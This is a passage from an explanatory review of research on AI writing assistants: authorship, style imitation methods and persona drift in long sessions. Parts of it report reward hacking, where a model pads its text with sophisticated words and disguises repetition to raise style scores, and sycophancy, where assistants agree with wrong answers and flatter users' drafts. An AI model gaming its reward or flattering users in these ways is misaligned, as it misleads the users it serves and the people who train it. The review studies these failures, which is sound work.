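Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. It depended heavily on the form people filled in. In a follow-up, 96 people chose the author's name from a menu that included AI, and 71 of them selected an AI label. For a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 credited a human writer. These are early results with an old model and low stakes, but they show that a signature can be a matter of convention. It is weak evidence that the signer feels the words are hers, and even weaker evidence that they are faithful.

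Even a strong feeling of ownership can have several sources. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 creative writers and found three: the style is theirs, the ideas are theirs, or they did the work. Style and ideas correspond roughly to voice and intent, but effort corresponds to neither. A writer who spends an hour adjusting a model's draft may feel that it is hers, though most of its stylistic habits are still the model's. Even writing longer prompts can increase feelings of ownership, according to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025).

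A writer's confidence in her own judgement can also change as she works. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1 and rate themselves before each new request. Over the session, their confidence that they could do the task alone tended to fall, and their trust in the model tended to rise. Those who lost confidence asked the model more often to edit their text directly, and they ended with less authorship of the essay, by both their own account and the researchers' measure. Those who lost confidence and then regained it asked for more feedback instead. The study can't show whether losing confidence led people to hand over the editing or the other way round, but it suggests that approval at the end of a session may come from someone who trusts the assistant more, and herself less, than she did at the start.

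Asking the author again a week later would let her read the text afresh, but she may have forgotten what she contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the sea and write a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the idea was their own but the chatbot had helped with the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 86% lower than when they had done everything themselves. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence, the odds were 95% lower. If someone correctly identified the source of 90% of the ideas they had produced and written up alone, they would do so for about 56% of ideas in the first case and 31% in the second. Participants also overestimated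 their accuracy.

An author's later "yes, that's what I meant" is stronger evidence that the text is faithful if she has her original draft in front of her. Without it, the sentences may seem familiar only because she has read them many times.

### Flattering feedback and revision

An author's approval of her assistant, as distinct from her text, has its own weakness. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be gently supportive, one told to put agreement ahead of the facts, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the version without instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

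In conversations with 200 people about topics such as a four-day week, the accuracy-first version was the least popular. People rated it 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the most agreeable version, and were less satisfied with it. Naveed and Fain call this mismatch the accuracy-approval gap. They can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the tone, because the instructions changed both.

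Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback. The assistant could comment but not rewrite. People who received accuracy-first feedback added 14.7 words on average, and those who received gently supportive feedback added 6.7. The other two groups added about 9. All four groups improved their emails a little, and AI grading showed no detectable difference in the quality of the final versions.

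This is weak evidence that flattery harms writing. Longer emails aren't necessarily better, and a complaint about headphones leaves little room for improvement. The popularity ratings also came from the conversations, so nobody knows whether the people who revised more liked their assistant less. The benchmark results are more worrying for authors. The version without special instructions usually gave warmer feedback on work the user claimed to have written, and almost always on work the user claimed to like. If an author tells an ordinary assistant that she is pleased with her revised draft and asks whether it still sounds like her, the assistant may just repeat her opinion.

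### The case for taking the author's word

A good objection to much of this research is that a writer's own paragraph may state their opinion poorly, since many people know their opinions better than they can express them. Röttger and colleagues call any systematic difference from that paragraph a distortion. If more than half of those who chose the AI version say it expressed their opinion better, the researchers need a good reason to overrule them.

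One possible reason is that people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers, then showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object in 91% of these trials, and many justified the answer they had turned down. However, they hadn't written these answers and may not have cared about the subjects. People are evidently better at recognising their own opinions, but in earlier experiments that reversed their moral and political answers, they still caught only between a third and a half of the switches.

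A stronger reply is that readers' impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less well when the text was AI-assisted. Röttger and colleagues had asked both groups some of the same questions about the writers, such as how confident they were. If the AI paragraphs had generally revealed what the writers were struggling to say, the match should have improved. This is an overall result, so the AI version may still have served many individual writers better.

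An author may also want to sound different. The Polish nurse would be delighted if an interviewer took him for a native speaker, though this would count as a distortion in these studies. Baumler and colleagues worry that pointing out leftover traces of AI style to satisfied writers could intrude on their right to decide what sounds like them. That right lets people sign and send a text whatever its LUAR score, but the nurse can exercise it only over changes he knows about. His approval is good evidence that he got the better English he asked for, but much weaker evidence that he also meant to sound more certain, more cheerful and less willing to change his mind.

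## How a model learns to write in one person's voice

If authors often miss what a model has added to their writing, a model that writes more like them would help. The four main ways to get one are to show the model samples of the author's writing, describe the author's style to it, train it on the author's work, or reward it during training for sounding like the author.

### Samples in the prompt

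The simplest method is to paste a few old texts into the prompt and ask for a new one in the same style. Nothing in the model changes, so the samples help only while they stay in the context window. (The next section looks at how well the effect lasts in a long session.)

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested this with the writing of 400 ordinary people. A model received five random texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, then wrote its own version of the sixth. A classifier trained on these people's real writing then picked the five most likely authors of that version. The table shows how often the right person was among the five, averaged over the four models that wrote both with and without samples.

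| Genre | Authors | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Author's real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Work emails | 150 | 28% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 19% | 30% | 90% |
| Blogs | 100 | 18% | 40% | 96% |

The high score for news is poor evidence of imitation, because subject matter again identified the journalists even when the model had seen no samples. The emails are better evidence, because samples more than doubled their score. Imitated forum posts and blogs still scored far below the authors' real texts. A second program, which judged whether each imitation and the original had the same author, accepted about 96% of the news articles and emails, 61% of the forum posts and 19% of the blogs.

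The informal genres are probably harder because their authors follow fewer shared conventions, so more of the style is personal. No human readers judged the results, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

### What newer models achieve

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026. They picked the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style from a pool of 2,144 Amazon reviewers. LUAR, the authorship model described earlier, matched every pair of reviews by the same person in this group. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a review of a different kind of product.

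LUAR matched 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations to the samples. The figure was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and zero for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2.

Gemini did well largely by copying. With a simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half, they found only 58 exact matches. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced its total only to 690. Gemini also reworded phrases from the samples, changing one reviewer's "before I had bought the Proctor-Silex" to "before I had bought the off-brand torture device". The other models repeated fewer whole sentences than the reviewers did themselves, which isn't ideal either, since favourite phrases are part of a person's voice.

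People with a more consistent style were easier to imitate for five of the six models. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Stronger models have come out since January, so these success rates may be out of date, but a high similarity score still needs checking against the samples because the model may have copied them.

### A written profile of the author's style

A model can also read the samples, describe the style in words, and write from that description. A profile of the woman with the bus letter might list short sentences, blunt verbs, sarcasm and a demand at the end. She could read and correct the profile, which she can't do with the effect of samples on a model's probabilities.

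Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, describe an elaborate version of this method. It starts with four of the author's texts and works in four steps:

1. The model fills in a form covering 28 aspects of style, such as hedging, punctuation, opening moves and paragraph length. For each aspect it records a pattern and quotes evidence, and for most it also notes what the author avoids.
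2. It drafts the new text from the samples, without looking at the profile.
3. It revises the draft against the samples and the profile, then scores the result from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, syntax, tone, structure and formatting.
4. It revises again, starting with the lowest scores.

Patel and colleagues tested this with three models on 8,834 research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, comparing it with a standard prompt that used the same four samples. The new method scored 10.2% higher on average on ROUGE and METEOR, which measure how much wording a text shares with what the author wrote. On DeepSeek's abstracts, for example, one of these scores rose from 0.23 to 0.26. A model acting as judge also rated the style 0.21 points closer to the author's on a five-point scale. No human readers rated the texts, and both kinds of score reflect content as well as style.

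Most of the gain came from the drafting step rather than the 28 aspects. Patel and colleagues also tested this step alone, using a single request that tells the model to work out the author's style silently, write a draft, and check it against the samples. This came close to the full method and scored slightly higher on DeepSeek's abstracts. Writing from the profile without the samples was worse in all 27 comparisons. A profile therefore seems useful for correcting a draft, particularly its formatting, but a poor substitute for the author's own sentences.

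*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found little difference between methods when similarity was measured with LUAR. A compressed version of Qwen 3, an open model, imitated 50 bloggers using samples, a profile, or samples together with examples of styles to avoid. Its texts had an average similarity to the target blogger of 0.49 to 0.51, compared with 0.48 without any information about the blogger. Real posts by two different bloggers scored 0.63, and posts by the same blogger scored 0.76. The model varied its style enough between bloggers that LUAR could usually match texts with the same target, but it did not come close to the bloggers' own styles.

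### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on one author's work. The training examples pair an instruction $x$ with a passage the author wrote, and the training reduces the following quantity:

$$L=-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the passage, and $P$ is the probability the model gives it after the instruction and the earlier tokens. If the model gives "botched" a probability of 0.01 where the author used it, that word adds 4.6 to $L$. Raising the probability to 0.2 cuts this to 1.6. Training on many passages makes the author's choices more likely even when the prompt contains no samples.

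*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared this method with prompting. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. The writers and the models received the same 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what to write.

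For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn each description back into the original passage. They left out the original passages behind the test summaries.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the AI passage. The figures for prompting were converted from the paper's odds ratios.

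| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preferences. It also seems to have removed much of the model's usual style, since an AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned passages shared little wording with the authors' originals, so wholesale copying doesn't explain the result. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author.

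The human competitors were other people imitating Atwood or Rushdie from 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned model had trained on all of the author's books. So the experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a skilled writer who has much less material, but not that readers would mistake the model's work for the author's. General readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

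### Training with a style reward

Fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing particular passages, while reinforcement learning lets it write something new and rewards the result. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy.

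The researchers first trained a judge on 100,000 pairs of passages from old fiction. Passages from different books by one author counted as a full match, and passages by different authors as no match. To make pairs with grades in between, they had a model replace some of the sentences in each passage. Both passages in a pair came from the same genre, which made it harder for the judge to rely on subject matter.

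The story model then wrote 16 stories for each prompt, and each story received a reward:

$$R=0.6\,S+0.3\,C+0.1\,F$$

The judge gave the style score $S$ by comparing the story with a passage from the target book. Another model rated the storytelling for the content score $C$, and a simple program checked the length and the ending for the completeness score $F$. Training made stories with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two stories both score 1 for completeness. A muddled one with 0.9 for style and 0.5 for content gets a reward of 0.79, while a better one with 0.5 for style and 0.9 for content gets 0.67, so training favours the muddled story.

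On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained models scored 0.98 for Austen, 0.96 for Twain, 0.82 for Hardy and 0.81 for Dickens. The best untrained model tested, which was about 15 times larger, scored between 0.37 and 0.66. But the same judge had supplied the reward during training, so the results mainly show that training raised that judge's scores. The trained models also tended to lose the French phrases in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and the dialect in Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, which a reader might consider essential.

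A model can game such a reward by raising its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The judge was adapted from a model for searching texts by meaning, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may still respond to vocabulary and subject. A story could then score as more like Austen just because it mentioned more drawing rooms. They also warn that using only 50 plots may have encouraged the model to repeat openings that had earned high rewards.

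Other training runs have produced similar tricks. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a model learned to add sophisticated words where they weren't needed and to disguise repetition by paraphrasing it. *DP-RFT* (2026) trained a model to produce artificial versions of private texts. Rewarding only embedding similarity raised the similarity but made the texts less useful. A fairer test of a style reward would use a different authorship measure from the one used in training, along with readers who know the author's work.

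### Why a good imitation can be unfaithful

Most of these experiments had the model write from a summary of a real text, so they tested whether it could express the author's points in the author's style, but not whether it could come up with those points itself. When Gupta and Ishihara supplied only a product category, the models had to invent the reviewer's opinion of the product.

Suppose the woman asks for a letter about her library's new opening hours in the style of her bus letter. The assistant might write, "The council botched the library hours, and everybody on my street knows it." This sounds like her, but she hasn't discussed the library with anyone on her street. By copying her phrasing, the assistant has made an unsupported claim about what her neighbors know. Patel and colleagues warn that their own method can repeat sentences from a person's earlier documents and invent figures.

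A better imitation may also make such claims harder to notice. In *Who Owns the Text?*, matching suggestions to people's style raised the share of AI text they used by about five percentage points. The suggestions may have been better, or the familiar wording may have given people less reason to check them. Matching a writer's style also doesn't protect her stance. Röttger and colleagues used a separate filter for that.

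A model can also caricature an author by exaggerating their habits. Given a profile that describes the author as blunt, it may make every sentence blunt. Sawant had a model list five traits for each blogger and then look for them in new texts. It found 54% of the traits in texts written from a profile, but only 43% in the bloggers' own posts. The traits weren't very distinctive, since the model also found 39% of them in other people's posts, and it listed quite different traits when asked again. Still, the comparison shows how a text can fit a description of someone better than that person's own writing does.

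Authors don't always follow their own habits. One researcher in Patel and colleagues' data wrote "we propose", although the profile drawn from four earlier abstracts included an instruction to avoid personal pronouns. An assistant that enforced the profile would have changed the author's own wording. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which pushing a model's word probabilities too strongly toward an author's made the model repeat itself in meaningless loops.

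### How many samples, and which ones

About five samples seem to be enough for prompting. *Catch Me If You Can?* found little difference between two and ten samples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and found that performance peaked at five. More samples also leave less room in the context window for the draft and the author's instructions.

Fine-tuning needs far more text, though nobody has established how much. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the size of an author's collected works and how often readers preferred the model's writing. But all 30 authors had published books, so the study can't show how well fine-tuning would work on a folder of 30 letters.

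The evidence on choosing samples is mixed. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, the classifier's success at finding the right author fell from 69% to 36% when the samples were emails on the same subject as the new one. The researchers suggest that samples on one subject show too little of a person's range. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, found that relevant samples beat random ones in every comparison. However, their scores rise with shared wording, and texts on the same subject share more words. For voice, the best samples are probably of the same kind as the new text but on several subjects. *Who Owns the Text?* cautions that people write differently in an email and a cover letter, so the woman's angry letters would be a bad model for a condolence card.

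### When the samples already contain AI text

Many people's recent writing already includes sentences from an assistant. If they give a model that writing as a sample, the model may learn its own style, or another model's, as if it were theirs.

The nearest test is a privacy study, Arefin and Hammad's *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased tweets in the style of 250 Twitter users, based on their earlier tweets. Two other models, acting as judges, preferred the imitation to the user's real wording 49.7% of the time. When Claude worked instead from versions of the earlier tweets that it had rewritten in neutral prose, that figure fell to 13%, although the judges found that the neutral versions kept the meaning 94.8% of the time. Ordinary AI editing would usually do less damage, because this rewrite deliberately removed slang, personal details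 and cultural references.

A model can't fully restore a voice that an earlier rewrite has removed. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025), models alternately disguised an author's style and tried to imitate it. The imitation brought back some of the style, but less with each round.

A personalised assistant that keeps learning from the author's latest texts could create a slower version of the same problem, because she may also pick up habits from the assistant. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this exchange mathematically. In its simplest form, the author's habit $p$ and the assistant's habit $q$ change like this:

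$$p_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,p_t+\alpha\,q_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=\beta\,q_t+(1-\beta)\,p_{t+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far the author moves toward the assistant in each round, and $1-\beta$ is how far the assistant moves toward her. Suppose she uses "but" 8 times per 1,000 words, the assistant uses it 5 times, and each moves a tenth of the way toward the other. Both end up at about 6.4, so the assistant matches her, but only because she has changed too. Under the same equations, an assistant that learned only from letters she wrote before using it would settle at 8, and she would return to 8. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured how quickly real writers adapt.

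## What happens to instructions and adopted voice in a long conversation

Most tests of imitation ask a model for a single text. A writing session can run to dozens of turns, and a model that sounds like the author in its first reply may not in its thirtieth. Researchers use the term persona drift for a model's gradual or sudden departure from the character or manner that a developer or user gave it. The term covers at least three different changes:

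- **The assistant's own character changes.** Its developers trained it to be reserved about itself, and after a long session it starts announcing its tastes.
- **The assistant stops obeying an early instruction.** The woman with the bus letter asked it to keep her slang, and by the tenth turn the slang is disappearing.
- **The assistant stops imitating the author.** Its new sentences sound less like hers, even if it still follows every instruction she gave.

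An assistant could keep its own character perfectly while losing the author's voice. Nearly all the experiments measure the assistant's character or how well it follows instructions, so their evidence about an author's voice is indirect. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a conceptual paper, further separates an assistant's voice (register and tone) from its identity (stance and role).

### Why an early instruction fades

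In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots standing instructions in a system prompt, had them talk to each other, and measured how well they followed the instructions. Within eight rounds, the chatbots drifted significantly from their instructions. The models, which included Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, are now very old, but later researchers still cite the proposed explanation, attention decay.

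To compute the next token, a language model gives each earlier token a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is a score for how relevant token $i$ seems. The weights add up to 1, so the instruction shares the total with every new token. Suppose an instruction is 50 tokens long and all tokens get the same score. After 500 tokens of conversation, the instruction has 9% of the total weight, and after 5,000 tokens it has 1%. Real models can give an instruction a much higher score than small talk, so the decline needn't be this steep. Li and colleagues propose reserving a minimum share of the weight for the system prompt. This requires changing the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial chatbots can't do.

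An instruction can also drop out of the context window. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) told a small model, Llama 3 8B, to write in a set style, such as a pessimistic one. They limited its window to 8,192 tokens and removed the oldest text first. The style held until about turn 36, when the instruction dropped out and adherence fell immediately to zero. Repeating the instruction every turn preserved the style, but the repetitions took up 40% of the window, which filled by turn 23.

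This experiment also measured whether the model obeyed a style instruction, and that style was much cruder than a person's voice. The results were steady before turn 36, but some fading may have gone undetected because the judging model rejected only replies that clearly lacked the style. Replies could become a good deal less pessimistic and still pass. Today's context windows are much larger, so an instruction is less likely to drop out this way, but compaction could have the same effect if the summary omits the instruction.

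### When the author explains what she wants bit by bit

Authors rarely give all their instructions at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models complete a task when the instructions arrive in pieces. They split complete instructions from existing tests into short messages, and another model played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user reveals that Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 every 15 minutes.

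The 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Their best attempts got only slightly worse, but repeated attempts at the same task varied much more. Models guessed at missing details, offered a finished answer too early, and then relied on that answer even after new information contradicted it.

This experiment didn't involve preserving an author's voice, but the same thing could plausibly happen to an author's intent. If the woman first asks only for "a letter about the 14 bus", the assistant may write a polite request to the council. When she adds that the letter is for the newspaper and that she is furious, the assistant may insert a few angry words into the polite request instead of starting again.

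Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost mainly because their interpretation of a request differs from what the user meant, not because they lack ability. They report that a method designed to close this gap substantially reduced the problem. If they are right, greater ability alone may not solve it, since even a very capable model lacks information the author hasn't given it.

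### Does drift keep growing?

If drift grew with every turn, a book-length session would be hopeless. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. They measured obedience to early instructions indirectly, by comparing the tested model's predictions with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, in the same conversation:

$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

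At turn $t$, the tested model gives token $y$ probability $q_t(y)$, and GPT-4.1 gives it probability $p_t(y)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these predictions is 0 when they are identical.

One of their tasks resembles a writing session. The system prompt told the model to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user's messages increasingly conflicted with these rules, asking for a more conversational tone and then for a personal anecdote. The divergence went up and down but didn't keep growing. To estimate the level at which it settled, Dongre and colleagues fitted this equation:

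$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$$

The level is $-a/b$, the point at which the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, which gives a level of 14.8. They interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far. But random variation around a fixed average, with no such pull, would also produce a $b$ of about −1. The result is therefore better evidence that drift didn't accumulate over eight turns than that anything corrected it.

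A stable level isn't necessarily a good one, either. Part of the gap between Llama and GPT-4.1 may come from differences between the models rather than from the conversation. In the task, the user's later requests also count as distractions from mandatory rules in the system prompt. In an author's own session, a later request normally replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, as in OpenAI's Model Spec. If the woman asks for a formal letter and later wants it chattier, a model that keeps it formal has ignored her later request.

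### The assistant's default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the assistant's own character from inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and also as an ordinary assistant. They averaged the activations for each role, then calculated a direction from the role-playing answers to the ordinary ones:

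$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_r$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for the ordinary assistant, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_r$ is the average for role $r$ out of $R$ roles. This direction is the Assistant Axis. The position of a reply's activations along it shows how close the model is to its default character. The consultant and reviewer roles are near the assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles are near the other end.

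Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. When the topic was coding or writing, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual assistant range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

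Within a writing session, requests for a particular authorial voice, such as "Can you make it feel rougher, more ironic", moved the models away from their default. Ordinary editing requests, such as a complaint that a draft was "too buzzwordy", kept them near it.

### How a stable default could replace an author's voice

An assistant that stays in character during writing is good for developers, but it may contribute to the loss of an author's voice. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues didn't measure how well the models kept anyone's voice.

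Suppose the woman asks once for her own blunt style and then sends twenty ordinary requests, such as "shorter" and "put the date first". If each request keeps the model near its default character, its new sentences may gradually take on the default style until her voice disappears, even though the assistant never behaves strangely.

The best support comes from *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well seven models kept playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. Scores for style, knowledge and staying in character all fell, and they fell further in the conversations with ordinary requests. Larger models' scores also fell, but by less. Every conversation fitted within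 the model's context window, so the instruction to play the character was always present.

The models were returning to their default rather than becoming erratic. They used fewer words and phrases typical of the character and more that were typical of the plain assistant. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two.

Defaults differ between models, and a model can adopt habits from its conversation partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into a recognisable style of its own. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up traits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. No human writer took part in the debates, but the results suggest that the woman's own messages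 might help keep the assistant close to her voice.

The inference may not hold. An editor can write a sentence in an author's style without becoming the author, and a model may be able to do the same while remaining an ordinary assistant. The axis measures distance from the default character, not distance from a particular writer. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure both distances in the same replies.

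The inference also raises a question about a proposed safety measure. Lu and colleagues limited how far a model could move from its default by correcting its activations $\mathbf{h}$ whenever their position along the axis fell below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\max(\tau-\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v},\,0)\,\mathbf{v}$$

If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, the position is 2 and the threshold is 5, the correction adds 3. The correction cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without hurting the models' results on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. None of those tests involved imitating an author, so the limit might make a model worse at that.

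### Drift and compaction in real sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied real rather than scripted sessions, 57 long ones from 29 people who used the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. Of the 57 sessions, 48 were software work, 8 were research or manuscript writing, and 1 was other work. The longest had 2,484 user turns.

The study measured the assistant's own character. The researchers copied a session at some point, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the original session. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A Claude model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap was the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. For example, when asked "What's your favorite programming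 language and why?", the model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

Of 23 models that continued the same long coding session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Newer models varied widely in a September 2026 extension, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

The size of the gap also depends on which model does the scoring. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. Comparisons between models were more consistent across judges. Most of the 23 models were continuing a conversation that a Claude model had produced, so their results don't show how they would drift in their own sessions.

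Drift was already present at the first checkpoint in the sessions and shrank slightly afterwards. Of four Anthropic models examined more closely, some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Text from an unrelated session produced about as much drift as the session's own text, so the cause seems to be exposure to real work in general rather than the history of a particular session.

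The effect also appeared after a manuscript-writing session, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.37, compared with 0.63 after the main coding session. After the manuscript session, four Anthropic models were worse at following a new instruction. When asked for one computer command and nothing else, they typically wrote about 3 to 10 times as much as they did after filler.

Compaction made little difference to the assistant's character. Across 169 compactions, the average drift gap changed by −0.03, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had set in advance as negligible. This result doesn't show that compaction preserves an author's voice, which depends on exact wording that a summary can lose.

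Ding and colleagues' results only partly agree with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that models stayed near their default in coding and writing conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, which both teams tested, also showed almost no drift on Ding and colleagues' questions, but Qwen 3 32B had a gap of 0.47 and drifted in all 57 sessions. These sessions were much longer than 15 turns, and the two teams measured different things. A model may act as an ordinary assistant while it works and still answer personal questions differently afterwards.

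### A reminder that works partly as a placebo

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift with a short scripted exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange restated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of answering a request with a single command. For comparison, they inserted exchanges with the same structure on unrelated subjects. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

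| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with a demonstration | 2.91 |
| Reminder given twice, without a demonstration | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and just under half of the reminder's gain. Any short, orderly exchange seems to make the model more reserved, although the reminder's content adds to this. On another test, of strict output formats, the content made almost no difference. The model followed the format 82.1% of the time without an inserted exchange, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions.

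The reminder may also have done more than restore the model's original reserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the main session and 3.00 with the reminder, so it was far more reserved with the reminder than after filler. The reminder also gave away some of the answers. For example, the model had to say what kind of code it found most beautiful just after reading in the reminder that it had no aesthetic preferences.

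### What to repeat, and when

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on models that had been told to adopt a personality. An adopted personality is closer to an author's voice, though the test still measures how well a model follows a description. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The study ran 1,200 conversations, each with 14 replies from the student. Other models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 as the conversation went on. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

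The researchers varied the content and timing of the reminders. Some came on a fixed schedule, and others only when the ratings had moved far enough from their starting point.

| Reminder | Timing | Slower decline than with no reminder | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| The same two sentences | After drift | 27% | 10.6 |
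| Full description of the student | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description of the student | After drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Correction of the specific behaviour that had changed | After drift | 87% | 18.9 |

Reminders triggered by drift had no clear advantage over reminders on a fixed schedule. They came after the student had already changed, and they came at least as often as the fixed ones. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. A separate model compared the latest replies with the original ratings and wrote specific corrections, such as an instruction to show more restlessness.

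The 87% may overstate how well the corrections worked. They targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so they may have taught the model to do well on the questionnaire. They also relied on an extra model, and the researchers didn't try them on a fixed schedule. More fundamentally, the corrections held the student to its early behaviour, whether or not that was a convincing portrayal. A similar system could preserve an assistant's first imitation of the woman even if it was a caricature.

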